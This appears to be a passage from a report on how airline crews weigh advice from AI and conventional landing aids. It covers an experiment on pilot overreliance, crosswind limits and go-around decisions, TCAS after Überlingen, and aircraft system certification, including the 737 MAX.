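The first row is Zhang and colleagues' measure of overreliance. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make this mistake as pilots without AI. Only two pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. The contrast looks smaller in the second row. Two of the eight pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for another reason, so five thought of the traffic, the same number as in the group with both kinds of support.

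### How far the numbers can be trusted

With eight pilots in each group, a few individual decisions can change the result. The 95% confidence interval for the sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to 39, so the data are consistent with anything from roughly no effect to a 39-fold increase. The researchers' significance test gave a probability of 0.02 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but slightly above the 0.017 that a common correction for three comparisons would require. If two fewer pilots had accepted Hanover, the probability would have been 0.14.

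The evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations is even weaker. The same test gives a probability of about 0.30 for six pilots against four, and about 0.16 for six against three. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper that draws on the experiment, claims that continuous hints led to less overreliance, which the results suggest but don't establish.

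The result is still credible, because it agrees with older experiments on automation bias and the think-aloud recordings suggest how it happened. But the setting was artificial. The pilots flew alone, so no colleague could remind them about the traffic, and they lacked some of their usual tools. Thirty of the 32 were first officers, and all 32 came from four German airlines. The scenarios also involved choosing an airport rather than judging a crosswind near the limit. Pilots might remember a crosswind limit that an aid ignores more easily than traffic, since they check the wind before every landing.

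Earlier research on flight planning points the same way. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy published an experiment with pilots in 1994. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Smith and his colleagues as the closest to their own, and cite it as evidence that recommendations increase overreliance. That work compared three versions of a planning tool, each more automated than the last, so it tested what happens as a tool does more of the same job. Zhang and colleagues instead compared recommendations with another kind of help.

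Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a new group of pilots. Later studies with pilots have mostly been about other questions. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), for example, tested language-model guidance that adapted to a pilot's mental workload, but only on preflight tasks, with eight pilots in virtual reality. A replication with two-pilot crews and a wrong or missing crosswind limit would be especially useful.

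### Decision times and red highlights

Recommendations were not clearly faster than hints, which weakens the case for accepting some overreliance to save time in an emergency. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those without AI, compared with 99 seconds sooner for continuous hints and 119 for both. Only the differences for hints and for both were significant at the 0.05 level. In the medical emergency, pilots with either kind of support alone were about as fast as those with none. The group with both was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, but the interval ran from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. When Hamburg closed, the decision was not urgent and the times did not differ significantly.

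Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to preparation. Pilots with continuous support had often already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they took the system's recommendation as confirmation and went ahead. Pilots who first saw the recommendation during the emergency had to check it, which used up the time the recommendation was meant to save. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine and the aircraft had flown farther by the time they chose an airport.

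Continuous support had its own drawback, because a colour can work as a recommendation even in a tool designed not to make any. In the Hamburg scenario, several airports, including Berlin, had runways with "medium to good" braking, which the program marked in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runways with a short comment or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, although they considered the braking acceptable. One said he looked at Hanover partly because of the marks.

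The same could happen with crosswinds. If a program turns red at 20 knots when the operator limit is 33, a crew may reject a suitable runway. If it turns red only at 38, the lack of colour may reassure a crew that is above the limit. Some pilots in the experiment treated an airport without highlights as confirmation of their own choice.

Some pilots relaxed a criterion until their preferred airport ranked first, then took the ranking as support for their decision. One pilot reconsidered when he could not get his choice to the top, which was a good use of the editable criteria. But a pilot who raises the crosswind criterion from 25 to 30 knots to clear the red mark has learned nothing new about the landing.

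### Why pilots disagree about recommendations

In the interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Supporters mostly wanted the aid to filter the airports, because a table of every nearby airport contains more than a pilot can read in an emergency. Fourteen pilots said that recommendations and ranking helped them focus on good options. Some saw no threat to their authority, since monitoring and questioning systems is already part of their job. Four pointed out that an aid could also correct human errors, for example by drawing attention to a good airport that the crew did not know well.

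Pilots who rejected recommendations worried about losing their part in the decision. One feared he would see Hanover recommended and simply take it. Another insisted that "the human is the master in the system" and wanted AI to do only supporting work. A third compared the problem to crew training, which teaches captains not to state their preference first because the first officer may just agree. For the same reason, an aid should withhold its recommendation until the pilots have made their own choice, as some of them suggested.

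Both groups have a point, and the experiment does not settle their disagreement. A recommendation seems most useful when the pilot already has a plan to compare it with. It seems most dangerous when the pilot has no plan, and pilots who have had no time to make one are also those who most want a ready answer.

The pilots disagreed about limits too. One wanted the system to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and leave company preferences and familiarity to the crew. Another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify landing above a limit. A program could help with that judgment by showing how far each option exceeds the limit and the drawbacks of the alternatives. If it only recommended a runway, a crew under pressure might not notice that landing there would break a limit.

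Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was getting the information quickly in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Few asked how the program calculated its results, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it had included, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. For a crosswind, the equivalent questions are which limit the program used, for which runway condition, and whether it accounted for gusts.

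## How to weigh a landing recommendation

A crew may use an aid's advice to be more cautious than the crosswind limit requires, but not to exceed a binding limit. If the reported wind is above the limit, the crew goes around or diverts, whatever the aid recommends. If the wind is within the limit but the aid warns of a problem, the crew does not land until it has found out why. This rule works for both landing calculators and language models because the crew can apply it without knowing how the aid reached its answer.

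### Why advice should count in only one direction

Under the rule, a landing has to pass two checks, the limit and the aid. The alternative is to land if either check allows it. Suppose, for illustration, that each check wrongly passes 10% of dangerous landings and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| | Both checks must pass | Either check is enough |
|---|---|---|
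| Dangerous landings that go ahead | 1% | 19% |
| Safe landings that the crew abandons | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Requiring both a recommendation to land from the aid and the crew's own check that the crosswind is within limits leads to more needless go-arounds but far fewer dangerous landings. This is worthwhile as long as running off the runway is much worse than going around. The second check adds less protection if the aid and the crew use the same wind report, but it does no harm unless the crew checks the limit less carefully because it has the aid.

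The rule would have changed the outcome at Chicago Midway, where the calculator displayed a positive stopping margin but the airline's tailwind limit for poor braking ruled out the landing. It would not have helped at Little Rock unless the crew had also looked up the right limit. A crew that follows the rule can still lose control on the runway. At Leeds, the rule would have allowed the landing because the crosswind in gusts was 2 knots below the airline's limit.

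It will also rule out some landings that would have been safe. Van Es showed that some aircraft can handle more crosswind than their manuals indicate, but a crew on approach can't determine whether its aircraft is one of them, and neither can most aids.

### When the limit does not settle the matter

Even when the demonstrated crosswind is not a binding limit, an aid's recommendation is a poor reason to land in a stronger wind, because the developers may have no flight-test data for it. A captain whose airline has set no limit can choose one before the approach, starting from the demonstrated value, as EASA advises airlines to do. An airline that wants to allow stronger crosswinds can adopt the manufacturer's guideline in its manual, which gives its engineers and training captains time to examine it.

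The second difficulty is a wind report close to the limit. A crew may land when the reported crosswind is one knot below the limit, but the report is an average and slightly old, so the true crosswind may well be higher. An aid with its own source of information can help here. A report one knot above the limit is just as uncertain, but the crew should not use the aid to justify landing. A crew that always used whichever source gave the lower figure would exceed the limit more often than it realised.

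In an emergency, every option may break a limit. The pilot in command's emergency authority, not the aid's recommendation, then permits the landing. The King Air's operator cited this authority after the 2025 landing in Colorado.

The crew then has to compare how serious each broken limit is, which depends on more than the size of the excess. Suppose a crew with a fuel leak can reach two runways. One has crosswind gusts 3 knots above the airline's limit. The other has less crosswind but is 300 metres shorter than the calculated stopping distance. The first is probably better, because many airlines set their limits at or below a crosswind that test pilots have flown, whereas the calculation for the second predicts an overrun. An aid can help by listing which limit each option breaks and by how much, since the crew can't make this comparison if the aid only names a runway.

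Some fuel emergencies begin as ordinary delays. A crew that keeps trying to land until it is short of fuel may have no good options left, so crews should decide to divert while they can still reach another airport.

### What a "within limits" message is worth

How often an aid misses a wind above the limit mostly determines whether a "within limits" result should change a borderline decision. The numbers in this example are invented.

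A crew receives a wind report that puts the crosswind just within the limit. Because such reports contain errors, the true crosswind has a 20% chance of being above the limit. One tool displays "within limits" in 95% of cases where the crosswind is below the limit, but also in 30% of cases where it is above. A better tool displays "within limits" in only 5% of cases where the crosswind is above the limit. A third tool only repeats the wind report that the crew has already used.

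Out of 1,000 such approaches, the crosswind is below the limit in 800 and above it in 200. The first tool displays "within limits" in 760 of the 800 and in 60 of the 200. So of the 820 crews that see the message, 60 face a crosswind above the limit, or 7.3%. In general:

**chance above the limit after the message = messages with the wind above the limit ÷ all messages**

To decide whether to land, the crew also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that an aircraft landing above the limit has a 1-in-200 chance of leaving the runway, and that leaving the runway is 5,000 times as costly as going around. The expected cost of landing, measured in go-arounds, is then:

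**expected cost = chance above the limit × 1/200 × 5,000 = chance above the limit × 25**

Landing is the better choice if this is less than one go-around, which means the chance of being above the limit must be below 4%.

| Tool | Messages, wind below limit | Messages, wind above limit | Chance above the limit | Expected cost of landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30% | 760 | 60 | 7.3% | 1.8 go-arounds |
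| Misses 5% | 760 | 10 | 1.3% | 0.3 go-arounds |
| Repeats the wind report | 800 | 200 | 20% | 5 go-arounds |

Only the second tool justifies landing. The third agrees with the crew every time, which may feel like confirmation, but it adds no information.

The same figures support the rule for a report above the limit. If such a report meant a 70% chance that the true crosswind was too strong, a "within limits" message from the better tool would lower that chance only to about 11%, and the crew should still go around. The tool's message can justify landing only if the initial chance is below about 44%, and a report above the limit would usually mean a higher chance than that.

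The example leaves out a lot. It treats crosswinds 1 knot and 15 knots above the limit as equally dangerous, and a crosswind just below the limit as harmless. It also assigns every go-around the same small penalty, although going around has its own risks and usually leads to another approach, perhaps in the same wind.

These risks are real but hard to measure. In their Flight Safety Foundation report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found from pilots' own accounts that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Such outcomes include exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits, so not all of them are near-accidents. Blajev and Curtis also judged 18 of 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports to be high-risk, but investigated flights are not typical. Air Canada's slides, *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around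 (SALGA)*, call the go-around the most fatal phase of flight by a factor of about 50 after normalisation, presumably for the short time that aircraft spend in it.

If a go-around were twice as bad as assumed, the threshold would rise from 4% to 8%, and the first tool's advice would justify landing too. If it were five times as bad, the threshold would reach 20%, and landing would be no worse than going around even without a tool. A crew short of fuel may be in that position. For a crew with enough fuel, a well-practised go-around and a better runway available, the threshold could be lower than 4%.

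### Why a fixed limit can beat a fresh calculation

A fixed crosswind limit does not account for much of what a crew knows on the day. An aid could in principle produce a better figure for a particular landing by allowing for the aircraft's weight, the width of the runway and the pattern of the gusts. There are still three reasons to prefer the fixed limit on final approach.

Pilots have little time for a new calculation late in an approach. At 140 knots on a normal descent path, an aircraft is about 40 seconds from touchdown when it passes 500 feet. Comparing a reported gust with a figure the crew already has takes a second or two. For a new calculation, the pilot monitoring has to enter the wind, check the runway condition and interpret the result when they should be watching the speed and the flight path.

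Plan-continuation bias, which pilots call "press-on-itis", is the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to justify another. Blajev and Curtis report that an earlier Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. It identified press-on-itis in 42% of them, and crews started a go-around in only 17%. The 42% figure doesn't show how much the bias raises the risk, because the analysts had no comparison group of ordinary flights and knew how each flight had ended, which makes a decision to continue look worse.

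A crew that wants to land can also rerun a calculation until it gets the answer it wants, which it can't do with a printed limit. Suppose a crew runs the first tool three times with slightly different inputs and accepts any "within limits" result. If the results were independent, the crew would wrongly accept 66% of crosswinds above the limit instead of 30%, and the chance that the crosswind is above the limit after a "within limits" result would rise from 7.3% to about 14%.

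The last reason is that the crew does not know how often the aid is wrong. In the example, landing is justified only if the tool misses fewer than about 16% of crosswinds above the limit, but a tool that misses 5% and one that misses 30% would display the same message. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, testers would need about 60 cases above the limit without a miss, and crews that obey their limits will never collect those cases in service.

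A developer could collect results from simulations and recorded winds. If the tool proved accurate, the airline could use those results to set a better limit for each runway condition. The tool's calculations would then affect landings through a limit that other people had checked before anyone was under pressure to use it.

A fixed rule can differ between runways. Blajev and Curtis give the example of an airline that requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. They suggest the crew could extend this to ten seconds on a long, dry runway if the company's procedure allows it and everyone agrees at the pre-descent briefing. An airline could write similar allowances for its own crosswind limits, but not for a limitation in the flight manual.

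### How rarely crews go around

A limit helps only if crews obey it, and compliance with a similar rule is poor. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach is unstable below a set height. According to the studies that Blajev and Curtis cite, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Airlines that track compliance told Blajev and Curtis privately that the rate had stayed at 3% to 5% for a long time, although a couple reported almost complete compliance.

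By these figures, a pilot who takes part in 300 landings a year experiences 10 to 12 from unstable approaches, nearly all uneventful. The UK CAA reported in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026) that the number of such landings had increased. Its *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) warns that crews and airlines can mistake a good outcome for proof that the margin was acceptable. Its data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that a later adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. Bad weather may account for some of that difference, because it can both destabilise the approach and cause problems on landing.

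To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots. Pilots who had recently continued one unstable approach and gone around from another were randomly assigned one of the two to recall. Pilots rated how risky or unmanageable the instability was on a scale of one to six. The average was 4.20 for those recalling a go-around and 2.36 for those recalling a landing. The two groups were about equally confident that they could fly a go-around and felt about the same company pressure to land. In hindsight, those recalling a landing were much more inclined to think they had made the wrong decision.

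The random choice controls for differences between pilots but not between flights. The go-arounds more often involved windshear (20% vs. 13%) and contaminated runways (12% vs. 6%), so part of the gap in perceived risk probably reflects a real difference in risk. Memory may also have widened the perceived gap, since a pilot who went around has a reason to remember the approach as dangerous.

Blajev and Curtis also argue that pilots ignore the rule because they find its criteria unrealistic. This is plausible, but the survey only partly supports it. Pilots who had only gone around agreed more with their company's policy than the others did, but the two randomly assigned groups agreed with it about equally.

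Managers often don't know how bad compliance is. Of 53 managers who gave a compliance rate based on their airline's flight data, 39 put it at 10% or higher, which was probably wrong in most cases. Many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although the crew must go around if it breaks even one.

Nobody appears to have measured compliance with crosswind limits in the same way. Compliance may be better, because a wind report gives the crew a single number to compare with the limit. Crews need a crosswind limit as well as a stability rule. In *Go Around Decision Making*, a set of slides for the Foundation, Curtis lists wind as a factor in 40% of 277 landings in which the aircraft veered off the side of the runway, and says 66% of these followed a stable approach.

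Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions. Such alerts fit the rule for advice because they can only make the crew more cautious.

### Why crews obey collision-avoidance commands

Airlines train crews to obey one kind of machine advice immediately, even if it contradicts a controller. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, issues a "resolution advisory", a command to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their first commands so one crew climbs while the other descends.

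The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 best explains the training. A Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing, all of whom died.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives the sequence. A controller in Zurich, working alone at night with some of his equipment switched off, noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew began to comply about two seconds later. The Tupolev crew kept descending, and the controller then repeated his instruction. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, says this may have confirmed their decision. The Tupolev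 crew also disregarded a later TCAS command to increase their climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands.

TCAS can reverse a command if a crew does the opposite, but only under strict conditions. According to the BFU, at least nine seconds must have passed since the first command, at least four must remain before the predicted collision, and the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending and the conditions for a reversal did not arise.

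The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow TCAS over the controller. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that US regulations already instructed pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, while the international rules were silent. According to the BFU, however, one technical annex of the international rules warned adequately against manoeuvring contrary to a TCAS command, while another document let pilots use their best judgement, and the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision. Albright adds that two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided in almost identical circumstances 17 months earlier.

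The BFU concluded that "recommendation" was the wrong word for a TCAS command, because the crew should respond in only one way. It accepted that the pilot should have final authority in principle, but wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

Four differences justify treating a landing recommendation otherwise.

| | TCAS command | Landing recommendation |
|---|---|---|
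| Effect on others | The other crew is relying on the opposite manoeuvre | No other crew has to act on it |
| Better information | The crew rarely has any | The crew has the wind report and the limit |
| Time | About half a minute | Often several minutes, and a go-around buys more |
| If the advice is wrong | Usually a needless climb or descent | Possibly a runway excursion |

By the same tests, an overrun or windshear alert that calls for a go-around is closer to a TCAS command than to a landing recommendation. It uses live measurements, it leaves little time for discussion, and obeying it usually does little harm. The crew should therefore go around first and investigate afterwards.

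Both rules set in advance which source takes priority, so that two pilots don't have to work it out in the last half-minute. At Überlingen, the manuals and regulations had not made that priority clear enough.

### A procedure for the crew

The procedure below applies these arguments to an ordinary crosswind landing. No study appears to have tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others.

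| Step | When | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the limit | Before seeing the advice | Evidence from experiments on other tasks, and one accident |
| 2. Fix a go-around figure | At the approach briefing | Survey evidence for preparing; argument for the exact figure |
| 3. Check the aid's inputs and omissions | When the advice appears | Evidence that hidden assumptions mislead; argument that this check would catch them |
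| 4. Recheck the wind | At set heights | Evidence that crews use old winds; argument for the heights |
| 5. Let either pilot call the go-around | Until the pilot selects reverse thrust | Survey evidence of a link; argument that it is a cause |

Pilots should read the limit for the runway condition, the visibility and the pilot who will land from the manual rather than rely on memory, as the crew did at Little Rock. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they saw it only after making an initial decision. Those people also liked the systems less, and most research of this kind uses simple tasks and participants without special expertise. An airline crew can look up a limit during the cruise in a minute or so.

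The go-around figure lets the crew compare the limit directly with a wind report. In the earlier example, the runway points to 270° and the limit is 33 knots including gusts. The crew can divide 33 by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway in advance, and write down the strongest acceptable gust for each likely wind direction. Because stations round the direction to the nearest 10°, it is safer to assume that the true angle is 5° larger than reported.

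| Reported direction | Gust at which the crosswind reaches 33 kt | Go-around figure, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 320° | 43 kt | 40 kt |
| 330° | 38 kt | 36 kt |
| 340° | 35 kt | 34 kt |

The crew goes around if the reported gust is above the figure in the last column. The allowance for rounding is based on geometry, and nobody has tested it on crews. Preparing in some form has better support. In Laboda (2020), *Why Go Around?*, Curtis says that pilots who went around had discussed the threats more at the briefing and were ready for a go-around. In the survey, pilots recalling a go-around also scored higher on anticipating one.

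After the aid gives its advice, the pilot monitoring checks which wind it used, whether it counted gusts, and which limit and runway condition it applied. The crew should then ask what the aid leaves out, as it left out the traffic at Hanover in the experiment with 32 pilots. Specific questions probably help more than a general instruction to verify the advice, which did little to help Skitka's students.

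Crews can check the wind at the same points where they already check their approach. Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3* describes a scheme proposed by Blajev and Curtis, in which the crew confirms the aircraft's configuration at 1,000 feet and checks every criterion at 500. The scheme strongly recommends a go-around if the approach is still unstable at 300 feet, though the article favors 200 for its writer's own aircraft. Adding wind checks at 1,000 and 500 feet extends that scheme. These checks come about 80 and 40 seconds before touchdown, and a new report after 500 feet still counts if it exceeds the figure. The crew should ask for one report at each height, since asking repeatedly tends to pick out a lull.

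At both heights, the pilot monitoring should read out the gust and the figure, for example "gust 34, figure 36", even when the wind is acceptable. Blajev and Curtis recommend such "active" calls because, when a pilot speaks up only about problems, silence could mean that the pilot saw no problem, missed one or was reluctant to mention it. They also argue that a new first officer flying with a senior captain would find it easier to state a fact than to offer an opinion.

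Finally, either pilot can call "go around", and the pilot flying then goes around without debating it. In the survey, 56% of pilots recalling a go-around said somebody had prompted the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those recalling an unstable landing. Prompting may well have caused some of the go-arounds, but worse conditions would also have led to more prompts. The stronger argument for going around without debate is that the crew may not have time to settle a disagreement, and a needless go-around usually does less harm than a landing that one pilot thinks is unsafe. Either pilot can still make the call during the flare and after touchdown, until a pilot selects reverse thrust, after which the aircraft has to stop.

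## How conventional decision aids are certified

A crew that goes around as soon as an overrun alert sounds has no time to check the equipment, but regulators have checked it years earlier, when the manufacturer applied to build the alert into the aircraft. The manufacturer has to state what the alert is for, work out how dangerous each possible fault would be, and show that the dangerous ones are rare enough. Parts of that argument depend on a pilot noticing that something is wrong. A landing calculator on a tablet gets a much lighter check, although a wrong answer from it can also cause an overrun.

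### What the alert is for

Approval starts with the intended function, a statement of what the system does and in which conditions. For an overrun alert on a newly designed airliner in Europe, most of that statement comes from EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*. It requires the same predictions and alerts as the UK text, and the system must work for at least dry and wet runways and normal landing configurations.

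A manufacturer can therefore meet the rule with a system not designed for snow, which covered the runway at Chicago Midway in 2005. The flight manual must describe the conditions in which the system should work, any limitations, and what the crew should do when an alert sounds. *Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting Systems (ROAAS)* (2025), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, calls for alerts in all commercial transport aircraft, with runway condition included in the calculation.

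The economic case for making the alert compulsory was close. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/001/R* (2020) estimated that requiring it on new designs and newly built aircraft would prevent 13 accidents, 9 deaths and 81 injuries over 21 years. Avoiding those accidents would save about €94 million, while the equipment would cost between €65 million and €196 million. At the highest estimate, the net cost would be about €11 million for each death prevented. EASA turned down a request to exempt business jets. In the United States, an FAA advisory group has strongly recommended that the agency adopt the European rule.

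The intended function also determines what engineers test. This alert's intended function does not include crosswinds, so its approval is not evidence that it helps with them.

### Failure categories and probability targets

Section 25.1309 is the general safety rule for systems on large aeroplanes, and it has the same number in the US and European codes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to comply with it. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge how each failure would affect the aircraft, the people on board and the crew's workload. The worst effect determines the failure's category, which determines how rare the failure must be. The category also normally determines the software level, which runs from A, the strictest, to E.

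| Category | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or more work | About 1 in 1,000, no calculation needed | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or much more work | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
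| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure exactly at the major target would occur about 600 times in the life of the fleet. A failure at the hazardous target would occur six times, and one at the catastrophic target would probably never occur. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic outcome. The FAA treats the numerical targets as guidelines, and a calculation that meets them does not guarantee approval.

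The authorities took several years to agree on how to classify runway excursions. The FAA had treated an uncontrolled excursion at about 30 knots or more as catastrophic, while EASA used a scale of speeds. The Brazilian, Canadian, European and US authorities agreed on a common scale in CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024). An excursion at more than 60 knots is catastrophic, one between 30 and 60 knots is at least hazardous, and a slower one is at least major. The same scale applies to the end and the sides of the runway, and an excursion begins when the first wheel leaves the surface.

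By speed alone, the excursions at Leeds (about 55 knots) and Midway (about 50 knots) would both be hazardous. Nobody was hurt at Leeds, but the aircraft at Midway killed a child in a car. Engineers using the scale do not have to consider buildings or vehicles near the runway, because airports vary too much. Their baseline is a dry runway and, usually, a stable approach. They always include a 10-knot crosswind and normally check whether stronger crosswinds, up to 25 knots, would make the effects worse. They go above 25 knots mainly when a single failure could become catastrophic. At Leeds the runway was wet and gusts produced a 35-knot crosswind, well outside the conditions engineers usually assume.

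### Losing the alert or getting a false "OK"

A system can be complicated inside and still fail in only a few ways that matter. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns of windshear ahead of the aircraft. It can sound an alert when there is no danger, give misleading information, or stop working. An overrun alert can fail in the same ways.

Suppose a manufacturer wants its system to display "RUNWAY OK" in green whenever it predicts that the aircraft will stop on the runway. No rule requires this message, but it might seem helpful.

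If the crew knows the system has failed, the failure has little effect, because the crew still has its own landing calculation. A silent failure is worse, because the crew sees no alert whether the system has failed or the approach is safe. A regulator could well rate a silent failure as major, as the FAA does for some protective systems without a backup. A false "RUNWAY OK" is worse still, because it gives the crew a reason to doubt a correct calculation.

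The numbers below are invented. The runway is too short for the conditions on 1 in 1,000 landings, and each kind of failure is present on 1 in 1,000, independently of whether the runway is too short. An overrun would happen at 30 to 60 knots, which makes it hazardous.

**unsafe landings = chance the runway is too short × chance the system has failed × chance the crew misses the problem**

For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA counts each flight as one hour, so the target is 1 in 10 million landings.

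| Failure | Crew misses the problem | Unsafe landings | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert silently lost | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Meets it |
| False "OK", crew checks as carefully as before | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Meets it |
| False "OK", crew often accepts it | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 2 million | 5 times too frequent |
| False "OK", no allowance for the crew's check | Every time | 1 in 1 million | 10 times too frequent |

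Whether a fault rate passes depends on what the engineers assume about the pilots. If crews accept half of the false messages, the message can be wrong on no more than 1 landing in 5,000. A regulator might make no allowance for crews rejecting false messages and refuse to treat short runways as rare. The false message would then have to be rarer than 1 in 10 million landings. The manufacturer's simplest solution is to leave out the green message and alert the crew only to danger.

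Engineers also have to check that the failures whose probabilities they multiply are independent. If the alert and the crew's instruments use the same faulty speed sensor, one fault can cause a false alert and corrupt the readings the crew would use to detect it.

### Where the assessment relies on the pilot

A real assessment cannot use the third row of the table, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. The manufacturer must instead show that the system indicates the problem, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists review the manufacturer's case, and complex situations may need simulator or flight tests. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can treat the crew's action as successful.

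In effect, this assumes that the crew always notices the problem. Experiments on automation bias make that hard to believe when the aid gives a false "OK". The students Skitka tested followed most of an aid's wrong instructions. Airline crews may do much better, but the assumption holds only if they catch every false "OK".

The tests used to justify the assumption may also overstate how closely crews check the aid's messages. A pilot in a certification simulator expects something to fail, while an airline pilot who has seen the same message be right for years is likely to check it less closely.

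The FAA's current guidance provides some protection against this. It calls for manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to use crew action as a substitute for sound design. It also lists overreliance on crew action as something to assess. But it gives no figure for how often a crew will catch a fault, so much still depends on the reviewers' judgement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

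Two accidents showed how dangerous a wrong assumption about pilots can be. Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had a fixed-rule function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

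Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so this rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond correctly, the rating would have been "catastrophic" and the design unacceptable.

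The faulty sensor also set off other alerts, including warnings of unreliable speed and altitude. Boeing had tested the unintended nose-down movement in a simulator, but without those alerts. In HeraldNet's *Safety board*, Dana Schulze of the NTSB called the full combination "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator". Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's finding that the alerts together did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

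NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers the certification process, not the pilots' actions. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert and indication a failure could produce when predicting pilots' responses.

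The FAA's first response also relied on pilots. After the first crash, it issued an emergency directive reminding crews how to stop the unwanted movement (FAA, 2021). The second aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA then grounded the type. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, so the aircraft's safety depends much less on pilots responding quickly.

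### What changed in the rules

In 2020 the US Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification. The FAA says its 2024 guidance carries out that law's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. A manufacturer now has to write down how quickly it expects a pilot to react, which gives the regulator a specific claim to challenge.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed section 25.1309 and standardised the criteria for different systems, including flight controls. Working groups had recommended much of this years earlier, and EASA adopted its own version in January 2020 from a proposal it had published in 2014, so the changes should not all be attributed to the 737 MAX.

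The new text is stricter about hidden faults, which matter for any alert that can fail silently. If a hidden fault could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the manufacturer must eliminate it where practical. Otherwise it must limit how long the fault can go unnoticed. One accepted way is:

**failure rate per hour × hours until somebody finds the fault ≤ 1/1,000**

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours would have to be detected within 100 hours. An automatic test at each startup would easily meet that limit.

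Manufacturers have also worked on human factors. A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group (GAMA, 2023) sorted the recommendations that followed the accidents into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews and pilot response times. GAMA (2024) then published a method for predicting crew errors, in which analysts state their assumptions, break down the crew's task and look for errors at each step. This should reveal more errors than simply assuming that pilots will cope, although analysts cannot use it to estimate how often each error will occur.

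### Designing for the crew's tasks and errors

Section 25.1302 requires that equipment suit the tasks the crew uses it for. Its information must be clear, precise enough and available when the crew needs it. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must help pilots detect and correct the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

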